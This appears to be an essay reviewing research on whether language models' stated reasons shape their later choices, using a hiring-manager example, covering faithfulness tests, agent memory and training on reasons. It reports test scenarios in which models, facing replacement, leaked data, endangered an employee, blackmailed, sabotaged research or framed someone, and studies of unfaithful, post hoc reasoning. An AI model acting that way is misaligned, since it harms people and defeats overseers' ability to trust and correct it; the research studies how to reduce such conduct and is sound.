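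Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect the effect in the second row. If a model judges candidates by whether their profiles give a certain fact, supplying that fact should help any candidate that lacks it, not only the one the model complained about. If the chatbot rejected B for lacking a writing sample, for example, a sample should also help an applicant it hadn't discussed. Supplying the missing fact did better here too, by 17 to 6, but this difference was not significant after the correction. The 22 to 5 result with six candidates was significant, although it depended on one model, Mistral 7B. Neither effect was significant among the three other models, which answered fewer questions, so the study may have been too small to find one.

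The strongest result did not depend on the content of the stated reason. With six candidates, the same irrelevant sentence drew the model's choice more often when it was in the rejected candidate's profile than when it was in an unmentioned one, by 36 to 9. The model tends to name its second choice as the candidate it ruled out, and almost any change may be enough to make it switch to that candidate. A manager who adds material to B's application and sees the chatbot switch to B should therefore check whether an irrelevant page would have had the same effect.

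In about 32% of the specific rejections, the model said a fact was missing when the profile contained it. Rastogi couldn't test these because there was no missing fact to supply, so the results cover only rejections where the fact was actually missing. In a pilot, the models rejected a candidate for a missing fact on only 20.8% of questions when left to explain themselves, compared with 72.5% when asked for a rejection. Accuracy was almost the same in both cases.

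Rastogi is also cautious about the main result. The missing facts read more naturally than the irrelevant sentences, and in the third of questions where the two were closest in fluency, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. An early version of the software also sometimes recorded the model as choosing a candidate it had just rejected, an error that would have produced six significant results instead of four. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

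### Keeping or deleting the reason

Rastogi asked each question again in a fresh prompt, so the model never saw its earlier rejection. The study therefore tests whether a stated reason describes something that influences the model's choices anyway, not whether stating the reason causes the model to follow it later.

Suppose the chatbot has turned down B because he sent no writing sample. Deleting that rejection from the context in half of the runs would test for binding. The invented percentages below show how often the chatbot would later recommend B.

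| | Irrelevant page added | Writing sample added |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rejection deleted | 20 | 30 |
| Earlier rejection kept | 10 | 35 |

With the irrelevant page, keeping the rejection in the context lowers B's chances from 20% to 10%, as expected if the model tends to repeat itself. But the writing sample adds 25 points when the rejection is in the context and only 10 when it isn't. The 15-point difference would be the effect of having said that the sample mattered, since a model that merely repeated itself would keep rejecting B even with the sample.

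### Giving the reason before the choice

A model's reason can affect its choice if the model gives the reason first. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, asked for the reason first when they had three models stand in for US residents in a survey about affordable housing. The prompts gave each resident's political party and whether they rented or owned their home. The models then said how strongly the resident would support two developments, one an eighth of a mile away and the other two miles away, and how the resident would vote on each.

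Each model answered 90 matched sets of questions in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a brief explanation, and the explanation followed by the choice. The table shows how often the choices in the last two formats differed from those made without an explanation.

| Model | Explained after choosing | Explained before choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
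| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

The explanations in the middle column came too late to affect the choice, so the differences there probably come from chance variation between runs and from the change in instructions. Subtracting those differences leaves an effect of about 17 points for Qwen, 9 for Phi and 34 for Gemma. Explaining first clearly changed what Qwen and Gemma chose, but most of the apparent effect for Phi also appeared when the explanation came after the choice.

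It is less clear that the content of the explanations was responsible. When they explained first, all three models mentioned distance more often, and Qwen and Gemma became less supportive of the housing on average, which could mean that mentioning distance lowered their support for nearby housing. But Phi's mentions of distance rose by 34 percentage points and its average support hardly moved, while Gemma's rose by only 14 points and its support fell the most. Cai and colleagues did not test whether the explanations caused the changes, and the extra text may have affected the answers in some other way.

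A model can also state a reason before its answer and still be justifying an answer it was already inclined to give. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested for this by asking models pairs of opposite questions in separate conversations. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere, and correctly answered no. The correct answer to the reverse question, whether the salt flat lies south of the river, is yes, but in one reply the model argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents and again answered no. It answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, and to the second 126 times.

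If the rule about hemispheres had been guiding the model, it would have applied to both questions. Arcuschin and colleagues gave 4,834 such pairs to fifteen leading models and counted a pair only when the model's answers were clearly skewed in the direction of a general bias towards yes or no. The share of pairs counted ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These models are no longer the newest, and the best of them already had very low rates.

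Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established causation. Rewording a question may lead a model to recall different facts, which may then produce the answer. They think post hoc rationalization is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias inside the model before it started reasoning. Either way, a reason the model gives in one conversation is a poor guide to the standard it will apply in the next.

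### When the choice becomes fixed

If a model settles on its answer early, most of its reasoning may have no effect on that answer. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues measured when the model gpt-oss-20b settled on each move in a small maze, where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers cut the reasoning short at many points, made the model choose a direction immediately, and noted when its preferred direction stopped changing.

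The model's preference changed about six times on average and then settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the text announced a move at an identifiable point. The preference had settled before the announcement in 99.87% of these, typically by more than 500 words or pieces of words. Someone reading the reasoning would have thought the model was still undecided long after its choice had stopped changing.

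The text still influenced the choice. Okcu and colleagues took the reasoning from one decision and placed it after the prompt for another, where the model had originally moved in a different direction. The model then gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that had originally followed the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to its own original move. This happened even when they transplanted only the first tenth of the reasoning, perhaps partly because the transplanted text described the model's position in the maze, so the model was working from the wrong location.

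A single sentence added to the model's reasoning, asserting that its second-favourite move was correct, could make it switch to that move. The model switched every time when it had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases. So a sentence in a model's reasoning can overturn a choice that may already have settled.

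The added sentence named a move without giving a reason, so its effect is better evidence about conclusions than about reasons. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model chose a direction blocked by a wall, although it correctly reported the wall when asked separately. The study covers one model and one simple maze, and the model's choice could settle earlier or later in a task such as comparing job applications.

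### Predicting new answers from an explanation

If a model's explanation describes how it makes choices, reading the explanation should help someone predict its answers to similar questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses this as a test of faithfulness. A model answers a question, for example about a patient's heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then uses the explanation to predict the first model's answer about a related case. The test rates an explanation as more faithful the more it improves these predictions.

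*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that the explanations helped predict the answers of every model tested, and concludes that a model has some knowledge of itself that an outside observer lacks. By contrast, people in Nisbett and Bellows's hiring experiment explained most of their own judgments about as well as strangers explained them.

Other results are less encouraging. According to Rastogi, an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues found low precision when people predicted models' answers from their explanations, although a later study reported otherwise. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the improvement in predictions to measure how useful an explanation is. Usefulness is a weaker claim than faithfulness, because an explanation can be useful without naming what produced the answer.

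Correctly predicting a model's next choice from its stated reason also doesn't show that giving the reason changed the choice. A chatbot may favour good writers whether or not it has said so, like a manager who cared about writing all along.

### Stated principles and choices in particular cases

Two studies have also compared the general principles that models state with their choices in particular cases. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked GPT-4.1 whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it said yes. It also chose to swerve a self-driving car into one person to avoid hitting five. But it chose not to swerve when doing so would kill two people to save five.

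Gu and colleagues measured such differences by estimating how often a model endorsed a principle across ten wordings of a general question, and how often its choices in specific cases fit that principle. A model that endorsed the principle nine times out of ten but followed it in half of the cases would have a difference of 0.4. The average difference over 23 general questions was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions on average.

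Some of these differences are not contradictions. Agreeing to sacrifice one person for five doesn't commit anyone to sacrificing two. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, which concerns human behaviour, not the model's own principles. When GPT-4.1 chose partners in the role of a man called Peter and a woman called Kate, it picked the better-looking woman for Peter and the man with the higher income for Kate. Peter and Kate had the same income and were equally attractive, yet its explanation of Kate's choice mentioned compatibility and financial stability but not her sex. This is better evidence that the explanation was unfaithful than that the model broke a principle.

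Gu and colleagues recommend starting a new conversation for each question because, they say, a model that has stated a preference often adjusts its later answers in the same chat to stay consistent with it. This would be causal binding, and measuring it would have been very informative. But they report only results that avoid it, so their figures measure how consistent models are without an earlier statement to match.

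The form of the questions also affects how large the gap between stated values and choices looks. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of sixteen values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. One ranking came from asking the model which of two values mattered more, and the other from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side, agreement between the rankings varied widely. When they could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the direct questions, agreement rose, for example from a correlation of about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. The neutral answers removed comparisons on which the model had no firm view.

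When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below. Some models gave neutral answers to most of the dilemmas, which left few choices to build a ranking from. The same model could therefore look principled or inconsistent depending on which questions allowed neutral answers. A manager checking whether her chatbot's stated standards match its recommendations should let it say "it depends" about the standards but make it choose between the applicants.

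Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's own ranking of the values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to comparing choices with and without the model's own stated standards in the context. A few models' choices moved modestly towards their rankings, but many moved further away, including those of all the Claude models tested. With the secret numbers, by contrast, a choice in the context almost completely determined the later answer. A model can simply repeat a number, but it has to work out what a ranking of values implies for each dilemma.

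Long lists may be part of the problem. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar instructions improved agreement by about 23% with a list of three values but only about 4% with a list of six. "A writes better" is shorter than any of these lists, so it may be easier for a chatbot to apply, although it commits the chatbot to as little as it does the manager.

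## How training and memory carry a model's reasons into later conversations

The sentence "A writes better" can outlast the manager's conversation with the chatbot if it is saved in a note, used in fine-tuning, or repeated by people in text that other people and later models learn from. Researchers have tested saved notes and training much more than repetition, but rarely with a reason that a model made up after choosing.

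### What agents save and reuse

Most research on saved notes concerns agents, language models that carry out tasks in many steps, such as finding and buying a product on a website. Some agents save only a record of what they did. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three such agents. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. For each new task, software found the most similar past tasks and put them in the agent's context, along with what the agent had done.

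The more closely a new task resembled an old one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled its old answer, even if the old answer was wrong. If the software then saved the new answer too, the mistake could spread to later tasks. The medical agent was right 16.9% of the time with a fixed set of 100 examples, but 13.0% when the software also saved everything it did. The driving agent's success rate fell from 40.5% to 32.5%, while the network agent's hardly changed. When the software saved only answers that the researchers had checked, the medical agent's rate rose to 38.9% and the driving agent's to 50.9%.

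These agents saved no reasons, so the results fit the sceptic's account, in which people follow the precedent of their earlier choices. A chatbot with a note that the manager's firm hired A might recommend people like A, even if the note didn't mention A's writing.

Other agents save an explanation. In Reflexion, a method Noah Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, an agent that fails a task writes a short reflection on what went wrong and uses it in later attempts. Like confabulations, these reflections involve guesswork. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent usually learns only whether it succeeded, so it has to guess which of its many actions made the difference. Unlike "A writes better", though, a reflection explains an outcome rather than a choice.

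Lee and colleagues give an example from a simulated house, where an agent's notes contained a rule that a task involving a lamp ends once the object is beside the lit lamp. The agent followed this rule even though the record of the earlier attempt contradicted it, and failed a task that it could solve without notes.

Researchers tested five ways of saving lessons as notes and collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without notes. A language model compared each failed attempt with a successful one to find where they diverged, and traced 52% of the failures to a saved item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 70 cases. In 86 others it was sound, but the agent misused it or applied it to the wrong kind of task. In the hiring case, "A writes better" could be a good reason for one job but mislead the chatbot on the next.

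These counts depend on one language model's judgement, and chance accounts for some of the failures. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without notes, it failed 9.7% of the tasks that it had usually solved. With three established ways of saving lessons, its failure rate was about the same or higher. With a plain list of short lessons, it failed 6.5%, so good lessons seem to have prevented more failures than bad ones caused.

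Linking each lesson to the record of the attempt that produced it reduced the figure to 4.5%. The agent was prompted to check that record if, for example, a lesson lacked detail or conflicted with another. The manager's chatbot could likewise save "A writes better" with both candidates' writing samples, and check the reason against them before applying it to anyone else.

### When a saved lesson does harm

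An agent can do worse by saving a lesson than by working it out again for each task. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared two versions of an agent that wrote guidance for its current task from records of earlier ones. One version deleted the guidance after the task, and the other saved it for later tasks. The table shows how often each version succeeded on new tasks, averaged over three runs.

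| Model and type of task | Guidance deleted | Guidance saved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

The saved guidance influenced what the agents did later and made them less successful in all four comparisons. Some of it may have been wrong, and it may also have taken up context space that records of past tasks would otherwise have filled.

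Saving reflections still tended to be better than saving nothing. Across three models and three types of task, Reflexion succeeded 52.9% of the time on average, compared with about 41% for a basic agent that saved no experience. The version that deleted its guidance succeeded 59.9% of the time.

Deleting a bad rule may not end its influence. Suppose the chatbot wrongly notes that the manager's firm cares most about experience. It recommends experienced people, and the firm hires some of them. Even if someone then deletes the note, a chatbot that studies the list of recent hires will probably infer the same preference again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. They found associations between suspect rules and the rules that agents wrote later, but they identified suspect rules by the success rates that went with them, so their findings do not establish that one bad rule caused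 another.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a related problem called self-reinforcing error. An agent that wrongly concludes that a piece of software always fails with a certain setting will stop using that setting, so it never collects evidence against its conclusion. In the same way, a chatbot with a note that quiet people do badly with clients would stop recommending quiet people, and the firm would be less likely to find out that the note was wrong. The survey proposes requiring each such note to cite specific failures.

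None of these studies saved the reason for one choice and then checked whether the next choice followed it. Researchers could do this with the earlier test in which the chatbot rejects B for lacking a writing sample. They would save the rejection in a note for half of the runs. In every run, they would then start a new conversation and supply either a writing sample or an irrelevant page.

### Teaching a model the reasons behind examples

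Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic write documents that describe how their models should behave, and fine-tune the models on conversations that fit the description. But the same examples can fit several principles. If a manager showed a new colleague her last five hires, and all five were charming and wrote well, the colleague couldn't tell which quality to look for in the next hire.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tried to solve this problem by teaching the reasons first. They took a model that had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained in good conduct, and trained it on a large collection of artificially generated documents that discuss the intended behaviour and the reasons for it. They then fine-tuned it on example conversations.

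In the simplest experiment, the fine-tuning examples expressed only preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before fine-tuning, one copy of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for American culture. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same examples. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

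This resembles the experiment proposed for the manager, which keeps the first choice the same, varies the reason, and then offers a new choice where the reasons favor different options. The examples were identical, so the difference between the two copies must have come from the documents, which means the content of the explanations mattered.

The documents may have taught each copy to like cheap or American things regardless of its cheese preferences. Models trained on the documents without the cheese examples extended the values less well, so the examples also contributed. The order also differed from the manager's case, since she chose first and explained afterwards.

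Li and colleagues then tested higher-stakes conduct. They gave a model the role of a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and could prevent this by, for example, leaking company data or endangering an employee. Their documents explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why it is risky for a model to reason that the end justifies the means. The table shows how often the models acted harmfully.

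| | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Examples that included a chain of thought | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, followed by examples | 5% | 7% |

The comparison method in the middle row, based on deliberative alignment, also gave the models reasons, but as reasoning within the example conversations. The table therefore compares two ways of teaching reasons. Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to the combined result. With far more examples, the comparison method caught up on Qwen3, and both methods brought harmful conduct close to zero.

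### Bare rules and explained rules

Li and colleagues also tested whether explaining a rule helps. They wrote three documents containing the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the values behind them, and one added many detailed subrules to make it as long as the version with values. Models trained with either of the longer documents acted harmfully less often than those trained with the rules alone.

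The explanations were most helpful in preventing models from reinterpreting a rule so that it seemed to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases when trained on the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

The manager might make a similar excuse next month by deciding that "writes better" really meant "communicates well", and so applies to the charming candidate. The results suggest that a model taught the purpose of a rule is less likely to stretch it in this way. But the researchers identified the excuses from the models' written reasoning, which may not have caused what the models did.

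### Examples with and without reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report similar results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They put the model in invented situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant had a similar opportunity and did not take it. This reduced the rate only to 15%.

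For other sets of examples, they gave the assistant extra instructions while it wrote its replies, then removed those instructions before training. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI in the world, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The assistant resisted temptation in these examples too, but it more often explained its conduct in terms of its ethics and values. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%. The chain of thought was switched off, so these explanations were stated reasons addressed to the user.

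The reasons probably account for only part of the drop from 15% to 3%, because the extra instructions could also have changed the tone of the replies and what the assistant proposed to do.

Another set of examples separates reasons from actions better, because the assistant only advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma and never has to resist a temptation itself. Training on this set reduced misconduct as much as training on a set of temptation examples about 28 times as long. In the last step of preparing the advice set, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

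What a model learns in this way may be tied to a particular character. In one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. After training on documents about the constitution, models also answered differently when asked what "you" think than when asked what Claude thinks. If the manager's firm gave its chatbot another name and personality, the chatbot might be less reliable in applying the reasons it had learned.

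Both sets of results come from researchers testing their own methods, mostly at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only some of the ways a model could misbehave. The researchers also chose the reasons, so their results show that reasons supplied by a developer can shape a model's conduct, but they don't show a model binding itself. Claude wrote the advice in the training text, but it was instructed to follow the constitution. This is more like the manager reading "A writes better" from a sample script thousands of times than giving it as her own reason.

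To test for self-commitment, researchers would have to train a model on reasons it had made up without such guidance. They could give it hundreds of pairs of similar applicants, have it choose one from each pair, and ask after each choice about either the winner's writing or the winner's experience. They would then fine-tune one copy on the answers about writing and another on the answers about experience, and have both copies choose between new applicants.

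### When explanations follow behaviour

In the training experiments described so far, conduct followed the reasons, but Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a case in which explanations followed conduct. They trained Qwen3 8B to explain what affected its own answers. In one task, the model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as "Hint: A". The researchers deleted the hint and recorded whether the answer changed. They then fine-tuned the model on accurate explanations of the hint's effect, based on these results, with a penalty for changing its answers to the questions themselves.

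The answers drifted somewhat despite the penalty, so some of the explanations used for training no longer described the model. Guo and colleagues looked at new questions on which the model's old and new behaviour required different explanations. The model's explanation fit the new behaviour in 79% of these cases. The figure was 82% in a task about judging who was in the wrong in a story and 63% in a task about refusing requests.

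They also changed the model's behaviour without showing it any new explanations. In one test, they added training on warm, sympathetic dialogue, which makes models more inclined to agree with users. The model's explanations changed along with its behaviour.

Suppose the manager's chatbot had this kind of training and later came to favour charming candidates. If she asked what had influenced a recommendation, it might correctly report that charm had. That would be useful to know, but an explanation that changes whenever the chatbot's conduct changes cannot keep that conduct consistent. De Bruin and Strijbos would call this downward self-regulation in a person, because the person changes what they say to fit what they do.

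When Guo and colleagues removed the penalty, training on explanations changed the model's answers much more. In the task with hints, about 54% of answers still matched the originals, compared with about 86% with the penalty. The explanations now fit the model's old behaviour better than its new behaviour. If learning to give an explanation had made the model act on it, its answers should have stayed close to what the explanations described.

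The findings have limits. Before the training, the model explained itself correctly only 14% to 18% of the time, even when given a few examples, so it did not have this ability to begin with. The explanations concerned one cue at a time, and Guo and colleagues found some evidence against their own account of when the effect appears. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity while it processed a question, its answer and its explanation tended to change together, with a correlation of .89. This suggests that the same processing helps to produce both. If so, it may be misleading to ask which leads the other.

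An earlier experiment weakly supports the same conclusion. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained two models to identify the word that most influenced how they had classified a text, such as "hate" in "I hate waking up early". They found these words by blanking out each word in turn and measuring the effect on the model's classification. On a sentiment task with short texts, the share of the larger model's one-word explanations that passed a faithfulness test rose from 14% to about 26%. Performance on the classification tasks did not change significantly. But a model can change individual classifications and still get the same number right, and the researchers mixed in other training data to preserve the models' abilities.

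A model may be more likely to act on some kinds of reasons than others. Documents about affordability gave a model a value it could apply to art or transport. Guo's explanations only described how one answer depended on one hint, and "the answer would change to B" gives the model no standard for answering the next question. "A writes better" is more like affordability, because the chatbot can apply the same standard to people it has not yet compared.

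### When other people repeat the reason

A reason can also last without any saved note or planned training, because people repeat it. Following Haidt, Leibo and colleagues, who model human decisions as pattern completion, explain how a justification that came too late to cause one act might help cause later ones. Other people hear the justification, repeat it and argue about it. They remember the arguments that worked and use them to justify similar choices. After enough repetition, an argument becomes part of what the brain draws on when it completes a pattern, so it influences choices before anyone asks for a reason.

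Suppose the manager's colleagues start to mention A's writing whenever they discuss a new post, and one of them adds a writing test to the next job advertisement. Two years later, a manager who never met A rejects a charming applicant because he did badly on the test. The stated reason, that A writes better, played no part in the choice of A, but it has affected this later decision.

It might affect the first manager as well. Leibo and colleagues suggest that people learn by following policies their group has adopted, even if they proposed something else. If she has to mark writing tests for long enough because her colleagues use them, she may come to look for good writing without thinking about it, a habit her own remark could not have produced alone.

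Leibo and colleagues report no experiment on this route, and it depends on other people finding the justification good enough to repeat. On their account, a group's own standards determine what counts as a good justification, so "A will fit in better" could spread as easily as "A writes better" in a firm that values fitting in. The theory also gives no special role to the person who first gave the reason. If the manager absorbs an argument because she keeps hearing it, it should influence her just as much if a colleague thought of it. A reason she states can therefore come to cause her later choices, but not because she committed herself by stating it.

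Something similar could happen to language models, which learn from text that people publish. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude learned some of its expectations about AI behavior from science fiction in which AIs behave badly. To counter this, they had a model write about 12,000 stories in which an AI handles difficult situations well and the narrator describes how the AI makes its decisions. Adding the stories to the documents about the constitution reduced misconduct in their tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although few of the stories resembled the tests.

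This is some evidence that reasons in published text can affect what a later model does. But the researchers gave the model a concentrated set of stories with a consistent message, whereas public text contains many competing reasons for any choice. The manager's chatbot may have told thousands of users that one applicant writes better than another, and some of them may have posted its advice online. Nobody has traced such a justification from a conversation, through public text, to the choices of a later model.

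## When a reason that began as a story becomes a real one

Other people can use "A writes better" as a reason in choices that the manager never makes. Whether it can become her own reason is harder to say, since it was not her reason when she first gave it. The answer is different for the choice she has already made and for her later choices.

### The first choice

In a 1963 paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) asked what makes something the reason for which a person acted. Many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with overturning that consensus. He described a reason as a favourable attitude towards acts of a certain kind, paired with a belief that the act in question is of that kind. For example, someone who flips a switch may want light and believe that the switch will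 produce it.

Davidson points out that a person can have such a pair, and so a reason for an act, yet perform the act without doing so for that reason. Suppose the manager had always admired good prose and had noticed early on that A wrote well. She would have had a reason to pick him, but if she picked him only because she liked him, his writing would not have been her reason. On Davidson's account, the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the act.

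The manager in the example is in a weaker position, because she formed no opinion of A's writing until her colleague asked. A cause can't come after its effect, so hiring good writers later can't make A's writing her reason for picking him.

One act can have several true descriptions, and a reason that explains it under one description may not explain it under another. In Davidson's example, a person who flips a switch to turn on the light also alerts a prowler to the fact that he is home. Wanting light explains why he turned on the light but not why he alerted the prowler. Similarly, if A was the better writer, the manager can truthfully say that she hired the better writer, but it doesn't follow that she hired him for his writing.

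Some philosophers reject the view that reasons are causes. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that these philosophers can also explain how someone acts on one reason and not another, by saying that some reasons move people more strongly. Even on that account, the manager's remark doesn't explain what she did, because a thought she had not yet had could not have moved her.

### Two defences of what people say

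One defence is that people like the manager are often right about their reasons and ignorant only of what made those reasons appealing. Sandis, who said this of the stockings study, also gives a hiring case. Frank hires Arno instead of Maureen because he believes Arno types faster. In fact Maureen types at least as fast, and Frank's belief comes from an unconscious bias against women. Sandis thinks it is true but misleading to say that Frank chose Arno because of the bias, since Frank acted on his belief about their typing and the bias explains why he held it.

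Sandis thinks that psychologists miss this because "reason" has two uses. BSE may be the reason for a cow's death, but nobody would say that it was the cow's reason for dying. Sandis would likewise say that the position of the stockings may be the reason for people's choice, but not their reason for choosing.

By his test, a reported reason is idle if the outside influence would have led to the same choice whatever the person took her reason to be. He believes that when packaging or position influences a choice, the reported reason is usually not idle, because these influences work by changing what people believe about the product. That claim goes further than the evidence. The researchers in the stockings study did not record what shoppers thought of each pair before choosing, so nobody knows how many chose because of a belief about quality and how many formed the belief afterwards. De Bruin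 and Strijbos raise this difficulty against Bortolotti's distinction between Sylvia and Roberto. Asking the shoppers when they formed the belief would not settle the question, because the reliability of their reports is what is in dispute.

Sandis accepts that some people have no reason of the relevant kind, including the people in Haidt's interviews who kept condemning the brother and sister after their arguments had failed. He suggests that this may also be true in choice blindness. He also mentions a second version of Frank, who thinks the two candidates are equally skilled and believes he is choosing at random, though his bias actually determines the choice. If this Frank later said that Arno typed faster, he would be inventing a reason. By stipulation, the manager is like him, so Sandis's defence may work for many real managers but not for her.

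The first Frank also shows that a real reason can be a poor guide. He may sincerely believe that he always hires the faster typist, yet hire a man every time. Holding him to his stated reason would not help Maureen unless someone timed the candidates.

Another defence applies to people who explain a choice they never made. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett imagine Helena, who tries on two dresses and chooses the blue one because it is brighter. The shop assistant puts the grey one in her bag by mistake. At home, Helena thinks she chose the grey dress and tells her flatmate that it is more elegant. The usual reading, which they call choice error, is that Helena is wrong about what she chose. The reading they prefer for at least some cases, choice change, is that she now prefers the grey dress and would pick it if she went back to the shop. Her mistake is to think that she preferred it all along.

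They give three grounds for taking choice change seriously. First, it is good policy to believe sincere reports unless there is a particular reason to doubt them. Second, people's later answers tend to follow the option they defended. Third, other research suggests that attitudes shift easily with circumstances, so a rapid change of preference is not surprising.

The second of these grounds is weaker than it sounds. In the faces experiment, people went back to their original preference after more than half of the swaps, so a lasting change can't explain most cases. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett also draw on the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who thinks that people come to prefer an option because they believe they chose it, and that their reasons follow the preference. If so, elegance is not the reason for Helena's new choice either. When people say "I chose her because she smiled", they are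 talking about the earlier choice, so what they say is false even if their preference has changed since.

The manager has not misremembered her choice, and Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett treat confabulation like hers as a different phenomenon, but the idea of a second choice is still useful. Suppose her colleague asks about A before she has sent the offer. She reads both candidates' writing samples, finds that A's is better and sends the offer. She picked A because she liked him, but she may have sent the offer because he writes better. If she would have held it back had the other candidate's sample been better, then her explanation became a real reason, though only for sending the offer.

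### Four tests of a motivating reason

In Davidson's account, favourable attitudes range from lifelong traits to a passing fancy that prompts a single act, and they need not have a respectable origin. A liking for good prose that the manager picked up last month from her own remark can therefore be as real a reason as one she learned from her parents, provided it plays a part in her next decision.

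Suppose that next month two managers, in identical situations, both hire the dull finalist who writes well. Both say "He writes better", as each of them said about A. One read the writing samples and chose him because of them. The other noticed that he used to work at the same newspaper as A, felt he was the right sort of person, and repeated the sentence she had used last time. Four tests would tell the two managers apart.

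The simplest test is whether the reason makes a difference. If we swap the two writing samples before the manager reads them, a manager who is acting on the writing should hire the other finalist. But this test can miss a real reason. If the dull finalist is also the only one who can start on Monday, she might hire him even after the swap, although she would have chosen him for his writing before it. A good experiment would first remove his other advantages.

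The content of the reason should also affect her later choices. A manager who has had to explain herself once may choose more carefully afterwards, whatever reason she gave. So the test is whether she favours good writers when the finalists are strangers who have nothing in common with A. One new decision would be weak evidence, because a manager who tossed a coin would pick the better writer half the time. A manager who tossed a coin for each of five decisions would pick the better writer every time only about 3% of the time.

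A person who acts on a reason should also give up or revise the choice when the reason turns out to be false. If the manager learns that a friend wrote the dull finalist's samples, she should at least ask him for a new sample. Finally, she should stand by the reason when someone objects without offering an argument. Both tests are needed, because a manager who ignores every objection would pass only the second, and one who yields to every objection would pass only the first.

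| Test | What happens | Manager who hires for writing | Manager who repeats herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | Someone swaps the two samples before she reads them | Hires the other finalist | Still hires the man from A's newspaper |
| Content, in new cases | Five more posts open, and none of the best writers resembles A | Hires the best writer each time | Hires whoever reminds her of A and praises his writing |
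| Refutation | She learns that a friend wrote his samples | Asks for a new sample before deciding | Hires him and says he has energy |
| Pressure | Her colleague says he prefers the other finalist and gives no argument | Keeps her choice and shows him the two samples | Gives way and says the other man writes well too |

Neither woman has to be lying. The one who repeats herself may be just as sure that she hires people for their writing, and an observer who saw only the one appointment would have no grounds for treating them differently.

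A third manager would be harder to classify. She reads every sample and always hires the better writer, but only because she dreads her colleague's reaction if she doesn't. In a similar case from Davidson, James goes to church to please his mother, but this doesn't tell us whether he enjoys pleasing her or thinks it is his duty. Likewise, "He writes better" gives the manager's belief but not the attitude that makes it matter to her. It seems fair to call writing quality her motivating reason, since it guides her choices, but it would stop guiding them if her colleague retired.

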